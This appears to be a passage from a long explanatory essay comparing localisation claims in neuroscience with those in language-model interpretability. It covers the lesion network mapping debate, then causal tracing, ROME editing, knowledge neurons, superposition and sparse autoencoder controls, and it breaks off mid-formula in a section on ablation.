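Martijn van den Heuvel, a neuroscientist in Amsterdam, tried the method in December 2024 to see how schizophrenia relates to other disorders. According to The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*, he noticed that a published network for psychosis looked much like those for addiction and depression. He then kept finding the same map for conditions with no obvious link, such as migraine.

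The resulting critique, by van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, reduces the whole procedure to one line:

$$\mathrm{LNM}=\sum (M\times C)$$

$C$ is a table of the average correlation between every pair of regions in the healthy brains, so each row gives one region's connectivity with all the others. Each row of $M$ marks one patient's damaged regions. Multiplying $M$ by $C$ picks out the rows of $C$ for those regions, and the sum adds them together. The shortcut reduced the computing time for 50 lesions from at least ten hours to under ten seconds, and its maps correlated at 0.96 on average with those from the standard software. Lacuna, a software package for this kind of analysis, now offers a matrix version to save computing time and cites the critique as further reading.

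Every study that uses the same healthy recordings uses the same $C$. If a set of lesions covers every region once, the method selects every row of $C$, and the final map shows each region's total connectivity, which network scientists call its degree. A region with a high degree is a hub. In simulations, even maps from ten scattered lesions correlated with degree at more than 0.44, and maps from 20 to 25 lesions, a typical number for these studies, correlated at more than 0.62.

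A brain with four regions shows how this happens. Let

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}0 & 0.8 & 0.1 & 0.2\\ 0.8 & 0 & 0.7 & 0.6\\ 0.1 & 0.7 & 0 & 0.2\\ 0.2 & 0.6 & 0.2 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose one condition follows damage to region 1 or region 3. Adding the rows for those regions gives (0.1, 1.5, 0.1, 0.4). Another condition follows damage to region 1 or region 4, and those rows add up to (0.2, 1.4, 0.3, 0.2). Region 2 has by far the highest score both times because it is a hub, although no patient in either group had damage there. It would also have the highest score if the damage were to regions 3 and 4.

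The calculation does not test whether either symptom involves region 2, though one researcher might call region 2 the centre of the network for the first condition and another might say the same for the second. To test this, they would have to look at patients with damage to region 2 itself.

### How similar the published maps are

Van den Heuvel and colleagues found 201 studies that used or discussed the method, and re-analysed 102 maps from 72 of them. Some pairs of maps were very similar. The map for post-traumatic stress disorder correlated at 0.73 with one for cognitive decline after brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, and the map for amnesia correlated at 0.80 with one for psychosis. The insula, the anterior cingulate and parts of the frontal cortex appeared in up to 74 per cent of the maps. Seventy-eight of the 102 maps correlated significantly with degree on the stricter of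 two tests.

Across all 102 maps, however, the average correlation, ignoring sign, was only 0.40. A correlation of 0.40 means that two maps share about 16 per cent of their variance. The Transmitter's summary, that the method gives a nearly identical map for any condition, is therefore too strong for the published results as a whole.

The random-lesion tests are harder to dismiss. Van den Heuvel and colleagues replaced the patients' lesions with lesions not specific to the condition and reran the method. They did this for disrupted agency, in which people feel they do not control their own actions, and for lesions after which smokers quit.

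| Original map | Replacement lesions | Correlation with the original map |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupted agency | The same lesions, rotated to random places on the cortex | 0.75 (median of 1,000 runs) |
| Disrupted agency | Lesions in completely random places | 0.84 (median of 1,000 runs) |
| Addiction remission | The same lesions, rotated | 0.48 (one example) |
| Addiction remission | 100 lesions from patients with mixed symptoms | 0.93 |
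| Addiction remission | 100 artificial lesions | 0.71 |

If random lesions produce much the same map, the original map is poor evidence that the condition has a network of its own. The correlations for the rotated agency lesions ranged from 0.06 to 0.92, so some random sets produced very different maps. But a typical random set produced a map so similar to the original that an agency map isn't reliable evidence without this control.

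Two of the paper's other arguments are weaker. When van den Heuvel and colleagues shuffled the connections in $C$, the maps also changed little, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.94. But the shuffling preserved each region's number of connections, which is the property they say dominates the maps. They also report that nine basic features of $C$, such as its hubs and main subnetworks, explain 93 per cent of the variance in the maps for which they had lesion data. That would be a problem if all the maps were the same mix of these features. But the features would also explain most of the variance in a correct map of the visual system, because the visual system is one of the brain's main subnetworks.

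This distinction matters when lesions cluster. Half of the amnesia lesions were in the thalamus, and the amnesia map had almost no correlation with degree (0.12). It correlated almost perfectly with the sum of the rows for the damaged regions, which follows from the equation. So the location of the lesions does affect the result, and the method can produce different maps for different conditions. The map may still add little to what the researchers already knew from tracing the lesions.

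Hubs may keep appearing because they contribute to many disorders. *Using causal methods to map symptoms to brain circuits in neurodevelopment disorders* cites evidence that damage to hubs can cause widespread deficits. But a hub that contributes to many disorders would not explain why a patient has migraine rather than psychosis. And since random lesions yield the same hubs, finding hubs on a map is not evidence that they contribute to many disorders.

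### Specificity tests

Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox at Harvard Medical School defended the method in a preprint in February 2026. Fox is one of its original developers, but Siddiqi had once shared much the same doubt as the critics, that every network came from the same healthy brains. Askham (2026) reports in *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* that Siddiqi changed his mind after trying to "break" the method and finding that the results still differed between conditions.

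Their main reply is that van den Heuvel's team left out the specificity test. In this test, researchers compare the maps for one symptom with maps from lesions that cause other symptoms, so that whatever the two groups share cancels out. In the four-region example, both conditions include region 1, so subtracting one total from the other leaves row 3 minus row 4. The score of region 2, the hub, falls from 1.5 to 0.1, and the remaining scores reflect differences in where the two groups had damage.

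The critique had discussed such tests. Control lesions from many disorders are scattered across the brain, so their combined map comes close to a map of degree. Van den Heuvel and colleagues argue that the specificity test therefore compares the map with the same baseline again and is easy to pass. They simulated sets of 50 lesions unrelated to any disease and varied their overlap on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). At an average overlap of 0.08, 10 per cent of the sets contained regions that passed both the usual threshold and the specificity test. This rose to 64 per cent at 0.16 and to almost all sets above 0.25.

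Lesions that cluster do have similar connections, and the specificity test detects this correctly, so these passes are not exactly false positives. It would be a mistake, though, to take a pass as evidence that a network causes the symptom, because lesions clustered around one important region would also pass. The test addresses the objection that all maps look alike, but it does not show whether the network explains anything that the lesions' location does not.

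Van den Heuvel told Askham that extra tests cannot fix a method that draws every network from one set of connections. His co-author Luca Cocchi told The Transmitter that "the method itself is probably not salvageable". Fox conceded that his group had never published a clear guide to the analysis and that readers could easily miss the importance of the specificity test.

### Random lesions as a control

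Other researchers want to keep the method but change the comparison. They ask whether a region connects to more of the lesions than it would if the lesions had fallen at random, rather than whether it connects to most of them. The threshold is then higher for a hub than for other regions. Interpretability researchers use a similar control when they run their analysis on a model with random weights.

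In the four-region example, there are six ways to damage two regions. Region 2 scores 1.5 in one, 1.4 in another, and less in the remaining four. A score as high as the first condition's would therefore occur by chance one time in six, and a score as high as the second's one time in three. Neither score is good evidence that the hub is related to the condition.

Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to published data in *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*. Their design was close to one that Andrew Zalesky and Robin Cash had proposed. They moved each lesion to a random position 10,000 times, keeping its size and shape and the overall amount of overlap between lesions. For 40 patients with visual deficits, the regions that passed were mainly the visual cortex and the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the eyes. For 43 patients with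 amnesia, they included the hippocampus and the cingulate cortex. For 20 people who stutter, the main region was the putamen, a deep structure involved in movement. No region passed for migraine, for 100 lesions with mixed symptoms or for 100 artificial lesions.

The two control sets gave the expected results, which is good evidence that the procedure controls false positives. The visual result is reassuring, but it was an easy test because most neurologists would have named the visual cortex without a network map. The migraine result might mean that the published migraine network was an artefact, or that 11 locations were too few to detect a real one. Those locations came from studies of reduced grey matter, so they were not lesions in the usual sense.

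Cui and colleagues also compared two related conditions, one in which patients are unaware that they are paralyzed and one in which they are unaware that they are blind. Both maps included a region associated with the sense of one's own body. After the researchers estimated what the maps had in common and removed it, the remainders lay mainly in movement areas for paralysis and visual areas for blindness. This is a harder comparison than one with a large mixture of unrelated disorders, and more useful because it can separate what the conditions share from what distinguishes them.

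The critics had also used random lesions as a control, and 70 of 78 maps did not clearly differ from maps of these artificial lesions, even at a lenient threshold. When van den Heuvel and colleagues instead shuffled the lesions within the brain's main subnetworks, 71 did not. They concluded that a better null model was unlikely to fix the method. Their results are compatible with those of Cui and colleagues if a few conditions have distinctive maps but most published maps are not distinctive.

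Random placement also has a weakness, because stroke locations follow the arteries. A set of stroke lesions could therefore differ from randomly placed ones whatever symptom the patients had. A comparison with strokes that caused other symptoms would correct for this, and a comparison with random lesions would show how much of the map comes from hubs. *A lesion-derived brain network of somatic symptoms for transdiagnostic individual application* describes a study that made both comparisons. It compared 21 cases with 97 lesions that did not cause the symptoms, and separately with random locations of the same size.

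### Where the dispute stands

Both sides now accept that an uncorrected map can show little more than the hubs of a healthy brain. They disagree about whether enough specific information remains after correction. Cui and colleagues list five replies arguing that the critique overstated the similarity. František Váša, who does not use the method, told Askham that the truth lies somewhere in between, because the critics had not shown that the maps contain no specific information. That seems right for conditions such as amnesia. For any particular map, its authors have to show that random lesions would not have produced it.

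Prediction would be a more demanding test than either kind of control. If a network map captures what matters about an injury, it should help predict new patients' symptoms. Váša pointed to a 2020 study in which the method failed to predict deficits after stroke. Aaron Boes, another of the method's developers, told The Transmitter that his laboratory often finds that it improves predictions. A good test would compare the network map's predictions with simpler ones based on the lesion's size and location.

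A map that passed all these tests would still be a hypothesis about causes. In *From Lesion Network Mapping in Humans to Causal Circuit Validation in Animals*, Tsukazaki, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) note that lesion network mapping relies on correlations, so it cannot show which pathway produces a symptom or whether a treatment should stimulate or suppress that pathway. They propose disturbing the candidate circuits in animals before testing treatments on patients. That would work for movement or fear, but not for dreams, because animals cannot report them.

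### Lost imagery and lost dreams

The application of lesion network mapping closest to dreaming concerns acquired aphantasia, the loss of the ability to picture things in the mind after a brain injury. The method was designed to find networks, but it again led researchers to a single region. They traced these patients' scattered lesions to one part of the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the temporal and occipital lobes.

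The fusiform gyrus is not among the regions that van den Heuvel and colleagues found in most maps, so the result is less likely to reflect only the brain's general hubs. It could still reflect where the lesions were. If many lay in or near the visual system, the method would tend to pick out a well-connected visual region, whether or not that region produces images. Two groups of patients would provide a better test. People with damage confined to the fusiform region should lose their imagery, and people whose lesions connect to it just as strongly should not have normal imagery. If many people in the second group could still picture things, a connection to the region would not be enough to explain the loss.

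Even a firm result would apply only to waking imagery. Many people who have never been able to picture things while awake report visual dreams, so a person can have one ability without the other. Losing dream images is also different from losing dreams, since Charcot's patient lost the images in his dreams but went on dreaming in words.

None of the studies of dream cessation discussed so far used lesion network mapping. The critique's main text lists insomnia and a type of hallucination among the conditions that researchers have mapped, but not the loss of dreaming. There would be enough cases to try it, since Solms's collection of earlier cases alone includes 45 people who had stopped dreaming completely, about twice as many as in a typical lesion network mapping study.

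Many of the known lesions lie towards the back of the brain, and mapping clustered lesions tends to show the network they sit in. The map might well include the posterior cingulate and nearby parietal areas. Readers could easily take this as confirming the hot zone or the default mode network, when the map had only reproduced the connections around the injuries.

The usual control group, a database of lesions that caused other symptoms, would not work either, because it would include many non-dreamers whom nobody had asked about their dreams. About a third of Solms's patients reported that they no longer dreamed, as did a third of those at Blagrove's head trauma clinic. The comparison should be with people who still dream despite similar injuries in the territory of the same arteries. The Berlin stroke study tried this comparison but could not recruit enough patients.

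## Crediting one component of a language model with a behaviour

Interpretability researchers have made localisation claims as specific as any in dream research. They have credited one neuron with tracking sentiment, groups of two to five neurons with storing single facts, and a band of layers with recalling facts in general. Neurologists can't retest a patient from 1892, but anyone who doubts a claim about a public model can download the model and run another test, as several groups have done.

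### The sentiment neuron

*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) describes a language model trained at OpenAI on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The model was a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, which read text one byte at a time and kept a running summary in 4,096 units. It was trained without labels marking which reviews were favourable, but one unit tracked this anyway. The researchers could classify film reviews from the website IMDB with 92.30 per cent accuracy just by checking whether the unit's final value was above a threshold. A classifier with access to all 4,096 units reached 92.88 per cent. Since the other units added only 0.58 points, the researchers concluded that this one held almost all of the model's information about sentiment.

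The conclusion doesn't follow. The other units would also add very little if they held the same information a second time. The way to find out is to take the sentiment unit away, which Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, did by training new classifiers with and without it:

| Units available to the classifier | Short film reviews | Customer reviews | IMDB reviews |
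|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| The sentiment unit alone | 88.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Removing the unit lowered the classifier's performance by less than one point on each of these datasets. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on 100 randomly chosen units each, and most did better than the sentiment unit alone. The comparison is uneven because these classifiers used 100 units instead of one, but the result confirms that the model held plenty of information about sentiment outside the sentiment unit.

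The sentiment unit was therefore nearly sufficient for an outside classifier, but not necessary. These experiments tested what a classifier could read from the model, without changing the model as it ran. Radford and colleagues did change it, by fixing the unit at 1 or −1 while the model wrote reviews. The reviews were mostly positive at 1 and mostly negative at −1, so the unit can influence what the model writes. To find out whether the model depends on the unit, a researcher would have to ablate it while the model writes and see whether the reviews lose their consistent tone.

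The name "sentiment neuron" may also be an overstatement. Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every short film review and classified the reviews again from the final values of all the units. Accuracy fell from 91.76 to 52.17 per cent, little better than guessing. When they instead averaged each unit's values over the whole review, accuracy stayed at about 89 per cent. The final values evidently reflect the most recent words more than the review as a whole.

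### Selective units and important units

Researchers who study image classifiers have argued over a more general version of the question. Some units respond much more strongly to one class of image, such as cats, than to any other, and researchers have argued over whether the network relies on these units most.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this by ablating units and measuring how much accuracy fell. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, selectivity and importance had a rank correlation of −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Nearly all of this correlation came from the early layers, and there was no relationship in later layers.

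Bolei Zhou and colleagues replied in the same year that single units can matter a great deal for particular classes, even when overall accuracy barely changes. Both groups could be right. Suppose that a network sorts images into 1,000 equally common classes, and that ablating one unit cuts its accuracy on cats from 80 to 30 per cent. If accuracy on the other classes stays the same, overall accuracy falls by only 0.05 percentage points. A researcher who measured only overall accuracy would therefore miss how much the unit matters for recognising cats.

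Redundancy can also hide a unit's importance, as with the parallel routes described earlier. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, cite a study in which ablating many units together showed that selectivity was beneficial, although the single-unit results had suggested otherwise.

Leavitt and Morcos penalised selectivity during training instead of using ablation. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that networks did not need selective units, and that learning them sometimes made performance worse. This is good evidence that a network can do the task without selective units, but weaker evidence about an ordinary network, which may have come to rely on the selective units it learned.

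### Information that a probe can read

To look for information in a language model, researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from a component's activity. If the probe succeeds, the activity contains information about that property in some form. But the probe is separate from the model, whose later components may use different information.

Suppose that a probe detects a property by computing $w\cdot x$, where $x$ is the activity at some layer and $w$ is the list of weights that the probe has learned. Suppose that the only later component to use this activity computes $u\cdot x$. If an experimenter shifts the activity along $w$ by an amount $c$, the later component receives

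$$u\cdot(x+cw)=u\cdot x+c\,(u\cdot w)$$

When $u$ and $w$ are at right angles, $u\cdot w$ is zero and the shift has no effect on the model. The probe can be perfectly accurate and still read a direction that the model does not use. Each layer has thousands of dimensions, so there can be many such directions.

Researchers usually follow a probe with an intervention. They pick the components where probes work best, edit the activity there, and treat a suitable change in behaviour as confirmation. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested how strong this evidence is. They used Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads, and 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. They trained a probe on each head to tell true answers from false ones, then selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes.

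Wang and Veitch found that the selected heads' advantage depended on the editing method. An established method, which shifts each head's output towards its average for true answers, made the model more truthful when applied to the selected heads but often had no noticeable effect when applied to 16 random heads. However, this method calculates its edit from the same activity that the probes use, so a head with a poor probe will probably also get a poor edit. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. With these edits, the 16 random heads did about as well as the selected ones, and both sets came close to the result of retraining the model's attention layers without restriction. When they edited 24 random heads one at a time, five worked just as well, and none of the five had an accurate probe.

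Five unrelated heads can't each be the only location of truthfulness. An optimised edit can apparently make a head produce an effect that it normally has little or no part in. The experiment does not rule out that the probed heads have a special role in the unedited model, and they did keep a slight advantage when the model had to rank fixed answers. But a successful edit is very weak evidence of such a role unless edits elsewhere fail.

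### How causal tracing works

The best-known localisation in a language model concerns facts. GPT-2 XL, a transformer with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to know where it keeps such facts. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching with three runs:

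1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally. The researchers save its activity at every layer and token.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The model can no longer tell what the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but copy one saved state back in, at a chosen layer and token. The model computes everything later from this mixture.

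Let $P(o)$ be the probability of the correct answer in the clean run, $P_*(o)$ its probability in the corrupted run, and $P_{*,h}(o)$ its probability when the researchers restore state $h$. The total effect of the noise and the indirect effect of the state are

$$\mathrm{TE}=P(o)-P_*(o),\qquad \mathrm{IE}(h)=P_{*,h}(o)-P_*(o)$$

A state with a large indirect effect carries enough information to bring back much of the answer while the subject remains garbled.

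Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 facts that the model knew. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer from 27.0 to about 8.5 per cent. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token, around layer 15, recovered 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the loss. Restoring only the MLP outputs at that token recovered at most 6.6 points, around layer 17, while restoring the attention outputs there recovered only 1.6 points.

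Restoring one MLP's output had almost no effect, so Meng and colleagues restored MLP outputs in ten neighbouring layers at a time and plotted each result near the middle of its group. The peak at layer 17 therefore comes from restoring layers 13 to 22, about a fifth of the model's depth, and does not mean that layer 17 stores the facts. The researchers inferred that the decisive information builds up across layers.

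They also checked that the effect on the answer depended on the MLPs. They restored a state in an early layer but held the later MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring states in the lowest layers then lost its effect. Freezing the attention outputs instead made no comparable difference. This is much better evidence than a probe could give, because the researchers changed the model's activity and measured the effect on its answer.

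These results led them to propose that the middle MLPs take in a representation of the subject and add facts about it to the residual stream, and that attention heads in later layers copy the relevant fact to the end of the sentence. They also conjectured that any one of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well.

### Editing a fact

To test the mechanism, Meng and colleagues devised an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which rewrites a fact by changing the weights of one MLP. It treats the MLP's second weight matrix $W$ as a memory that returns a value vector $v$ when it receives a key vector $k$. An edit has three steps:

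1. The researchers run the model on short texts that end with the subject and average the activity inside the MLP at its last token. This average is the key, $k_*$.
2. They search for an MLP output $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer, such as "Paris" for the Space Needle, without changing its general description of the subject.
3. They change the matrix so that the key now retrieves the new value:

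$$\hat W=W+\frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}$$

Here $C$ summarises how keys vary across ordinary text and is included to limit the damage to other memories. Multiplying both sides by $k_*$ gives $\hat Wk_*=v_*$, as intended.

Meng and colleagues tested their edits on 7,500 false facts. After essentially every edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the correct one, and this held for 96.4 per cent of rephrased prompts. For prompts about similar subjects, the correct answer was still more probable in 75.4 per cent of cases, compared with 78.1 per cent before editing. On average, edits carried over best to rephrased prompts when made at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, where tracing had also found the largest effects. The researchers took this match as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts.

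### Where tracing and editing disagree

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing shows where to edit a particular fact, as it should if it shows where the fact is stored. This required comparing results for individual facts rather than averages. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 28-layer model, and edited each fact at several layers. Edits within layers 4 to 9, the usual range for editing, worked even though many facts had their largest tracing effects outside that range.

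At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, larger tracing effects went with slightly less successful edits (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then asked how much of the variation in edit success they could predict:

| Information used for the prediction | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| The tracing effect at that layer | 1.6% |
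| Both | 94.8% |

Once they knew the layer, tracing added 0.1 percentage points.

ROME's average success was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last, which may have left too little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with other measures of success, other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these experiments the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, leaving much more for tracing to explain, but tracing results never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing did comparatively well when the editing task used the same noisy prompts as tracing, but even then it was better to always edit an early-to-middle layer than to choose the layer by tracing.

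The result could mean that the localisation was wrong, and tracing picks out states that have little to do with the stored fact. It could also mean that the localisation was right, but knowing where a model normally carries a fact does not tell an editor where to override it. An edit can work by overriding the fact somewhere other than where it is stored, so a successful edit does not show where the model stored the original.

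Hase and colleagues favour the view that tracing and editing are suited to different questions, and their results support it. Edits succeeded at almost every layer, including layers where tracing effects were weak, so edit success cannot show where a fact is stored and cannot confirm or refute a trace. When they used ablation instead of tracing, it predicted edit success no better. Since both ways of locating a fact failed to predict where edits work, it is more likely that editing depends on something else.

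The finding weakens the use of ROME as confirmation more than it weakens causal tracing. Meng and colleagues were right that middle layers are good places to edit on average, but these layers seem to be good places to edit regardless of where the causal trace for a particular fact peaks. Their conjecture that any middle-layer MLP could store any fact already implied that a successful edit at one layer would not show that the original fact was stored there.

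Researchers still locate knowledge in a model before editing it. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) applies causal tracing to models that take spoken prompts, then edits the layers that tracing identifies. Developers who want a model to forget something often take a similar approach, changing only the parameters thought to hold the unwanted knowledge. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) consider it uncertain whether this works, because few evaluations have properly measured how much other knowledge the model loses.

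### Knowledge neurons

A bolder claim about facts came from Damai Dai and colleagues, who in 2022 attributed single facts to between two and five "knowledge neurons" in the MLPs of BERT, an early transformer that fills in missing words. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, describe how the method scores each neuron:

$$\alpha_i=\bar w_i\int_0^1 P'(\gamma\,\bar w_i)\,d\gamma$$

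Here $\bar w_i$ is the neuron's normal activation, and $P'$ is the rate at which the probability of the correct answer changes with that activation. The score adds up these changes as the activation rises from zero to its normal value. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral works out to

$$\alpha_i=P(\bar w_i)-P(0)$$

which is exactly how much probability the model would lose if someone set that neuron to zero.

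Dai and colleagues supported their claim by setting the selected neurons to zero, which made the correct answer less probable. Given the formula, this largely repeats the measurement used to select the neurons. They also found that other answers changed very little, which is more informative because the score does not guarantee it.

Niu and colleagues applied the same method to grammar. They found one BERT neuron that mattered for both "this" and "that", and another that mattered for both "these" and "those", so grammar appeared to be as localised as facts. Editing these neurons changed the probabilities of words but seldom changed which word was most probable.

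Niu and colleagues also set stricter tests for edited facts. If an edit changes the capital of Canada to Rome, the model should also complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada". If an edit changes the model's answer about who treats a toothache, it should also change the answer about who treats tooth pain. The editing method ROME failed both tests. Niu and colleagues concluded that MLPs store patterns of word use, which do not amount to knowledge.

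Finding neurons for grammar is no evidence against neurons for facts, since a model could have both. The grammar result does undermine the idea that the method had found a special store of knowledge. The failed reversals are also compatible with localisation if the claim is narrower. Meng and colleagues had already acknowledged that the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from the reverse statement, so changing both takes two edits. A model may store in one place the tendency to continue one kind of sentence, without storing there everything we would call knowing the fact. Hughlings Jackson drew a similar distinction between forming a proposition and understanding one.

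Even the narrower claim is doubtful for knowledge neurons. When Meng and colleagues tried editing GPT-2 XL through its knowledge neurons, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the original one in 28.7 per cent of cases, compared with 22.2 per cent before any edit. Dai's group had developed the method for BERT, which may explain some of the failure, but the result still leaves little confidence in knowledge neurons as a general account of how language models store facts.

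### Several layers and spare routes

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, asked which layers must process a name before the model can produce a fact about it. One of their prompts was "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They first found the earliest layer after which they could freeze the representation of the name and still get "German". They then searched for a minimal path, a set of layers that was enough to produce the answer, none of which they could remove without losing it. Only the layers on the path processed Merkel's name, while the layers in between received activity from the same prompt with Bill Gates's name in place of hers.

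They did this for 2,000 facts in each of two models:

| | Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | Qwen3 8B (36 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Average last layer of the main path | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Average number of layers on it, counting the embedding | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33% | 79% |
| Facts with a different, alternative path | 80% | 83% |
| Average last layer of the alternative path | 13.9 | 18.1 |

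Almost no fact depended on a single layer. In the earlier terms for distributed functions, the main path is a chain and the alternative path runs parallel to it. This resembles self-repair, in which later components partly make up for an ablation within the same run.

The title overstates how scattered the process is, at least for Llama. Two-thirds of its main paths skip no layers, and on average they end before layer 5 of 32. That is a fairly compact location, though much larger than a neuron or a single MLP. The alternative paths are hard to interpret because Hochman and colleagues found them by interfering with the model, and they acknowledge that it may never use them in an ordinary run. But they tried only a small share of the possible combinations, so there may be many more such paths.

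They offer an explanation for the mismatch between tracing and editing. If recall takes several necessary steps, an edit can succeed by changing any one of them, whether or not the fact is stored there. This fits the results of Hase and colleagues well but needs a direct test. Researchers could edit the same facts at layers on and off their main paths, particularly in Qwen, where many early layers lie off the path. If edits worked equally well at both, necessity would not explain their success either.

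A model may keep a fact in different places depending on how someone asks for it. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports that models store facts from their original training in places specific to the type of task. It also cites 2025 work in which models stored newly learned facts several times, in different layers that supported different kinds of reasoning. A trace based on one sentence pattern could then be correct for that pattern but miss the copy that the model uses for a multiple-choice question.

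Some recent evidence favours much narrower localisation. Neuroscientists have long debated whether the brain has "grandmother cells", each of which responds to one particular person or thing. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) describes a search for their equivalent in seven language models, using 200 well-known names. Every model had candidate neurons in its early layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, activating such a neuron at a placeholder word could give the model access to facts about the matching person or place. Activating a neuron for a different person or place was less effective, and this control makes the result more convincing than a successful edit alone. The effects were weaker and less consistent in the other six models.

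These neurons seem to identify who or what a sentence is about, and they do not have to store the facts about that subject. A single neuron in an early layer could detect Angela Merkel, and the model might still need several more layers to determine that her mother tongue is German.

### Why a neuron may be the wrong unit

Claims about single neurons also assume that a neuron is a natural unit to credit with something. The superposition hypothesis gives a reason to doubt this. It holds that a network represents more features than it has neurons, by assigning each feature a direction in the space of possible activity and letting the directions overlap. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write it as

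$$x=\sum_{j=1}^{m}a_j f_j,\qquad m\gg n$$

where $x$ lists the activity of $n$ neurons, $f_j$ is the direction for feature $j$, and $a_j$ is how strongly that feature is present. At any moment most of the $a_j$ are zero, which keeps the overlapping features from interfering too much.

Two neurons can represent three features in this way if the directions are 120 degrees apart:

$$f_1=(1,\,0),\quad f_2=(-0.5,\,0.87),\quad f_3=(-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

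Suppose later components measure a feature by multiplying each neuron's activity by the corresponding entry in the feature's direction and adding the results. If only feature 2 is present, the readings are 1 for feature 2 and −0.5 for the other two, and later components can ignore the negative values. Ablating the first neuron by setting it to zero removes feature 1 completely and lowers the readings for features 2 and 3 from 1 to 0.75. An experimenter who tested only feature 1 would conclude that the first neuron was dedicated to it, although the neuron also contributes a quarter of the reading for each of the others.

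Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, a property researchers call polysemanticity. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns that this doesn't prove superposition. Two neurons could represent just two features along directions halfway between them. Both neurons would then respond to both features, even though each feature could have had its own neuron. With or without superposition, crediting one such neuron with one feature would be a mistake.

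### Features from models that have learned nothing

The usual remedy is to train sparse autoencoders to recover the directions $f_j$. Researchers then judge the learned features largely by whether they are interpretable. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested that standard with a control much like the random lesions in brain network mapping. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models of various sizes and on untrained versions of the same models with random weights.

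To score a feature, a language model reads passages that activate the feature and writes a short explanation of what it represents. The model then uses the explanation to judge whether marked words in other passages activate the feature. In many settings, especially with larger models, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones. Scores fell nearly to chance only in a further control, where Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a word a new random embedding.

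That control suggests that an interpretable feature can reflect the text rather than anything the model learned to do. Even in a random network, the same word always starts from the same embedding, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds to that word and is easy to explain. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks typically responded to one or a few words at every depth. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. They therefore accept that autoencoders may well find real features in trained models, but argue that a high average interpretability score is not evidence of this.

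Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model but held some parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary ones. In artificial data where the true features were known, three of four leading types of autoencoder recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, though they reproduced 71 per cent of the variation in the activity.

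At least one type of restricted autoencoder was not purely random, because it could turn each direction by up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point, which leaves considerable room for learning. The comparison is still a problem for crediting a learned feature with a behaviour, because it included interventions. When Korznikov and colleagues tested how precisely they could edit a language model through individual features, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72. Interventions are supposed to provide the causal evidence that an interpretable label lacks, but here, as with the random attention heads, their results did not distinguish the favoured components from the controls.

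## What removing a component from a neural network shows

Ablation is interpretability's closest equivalent to a lesion, and it avoids much of what makes strokes hard to interpret. An experimenter can remove exactly one attention head, put it back, and run the same prompt again. A stroke can also damage neighbouring regions supplied by the same artery, and the brain may slowly recover afterwards, whereas the model's weights stay the same. But the experimenter must choose what later components receive in place of the missing output, and the result depends on how those components respond to it.

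### Four ways to remove a component

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare the usual choices. Let $A(x)$ be a component's normal output on prompt $x$, and let $M_A(x,a)$ be the model's prediction when the experimenter replaces that output with $a$. They measure the component's importance as

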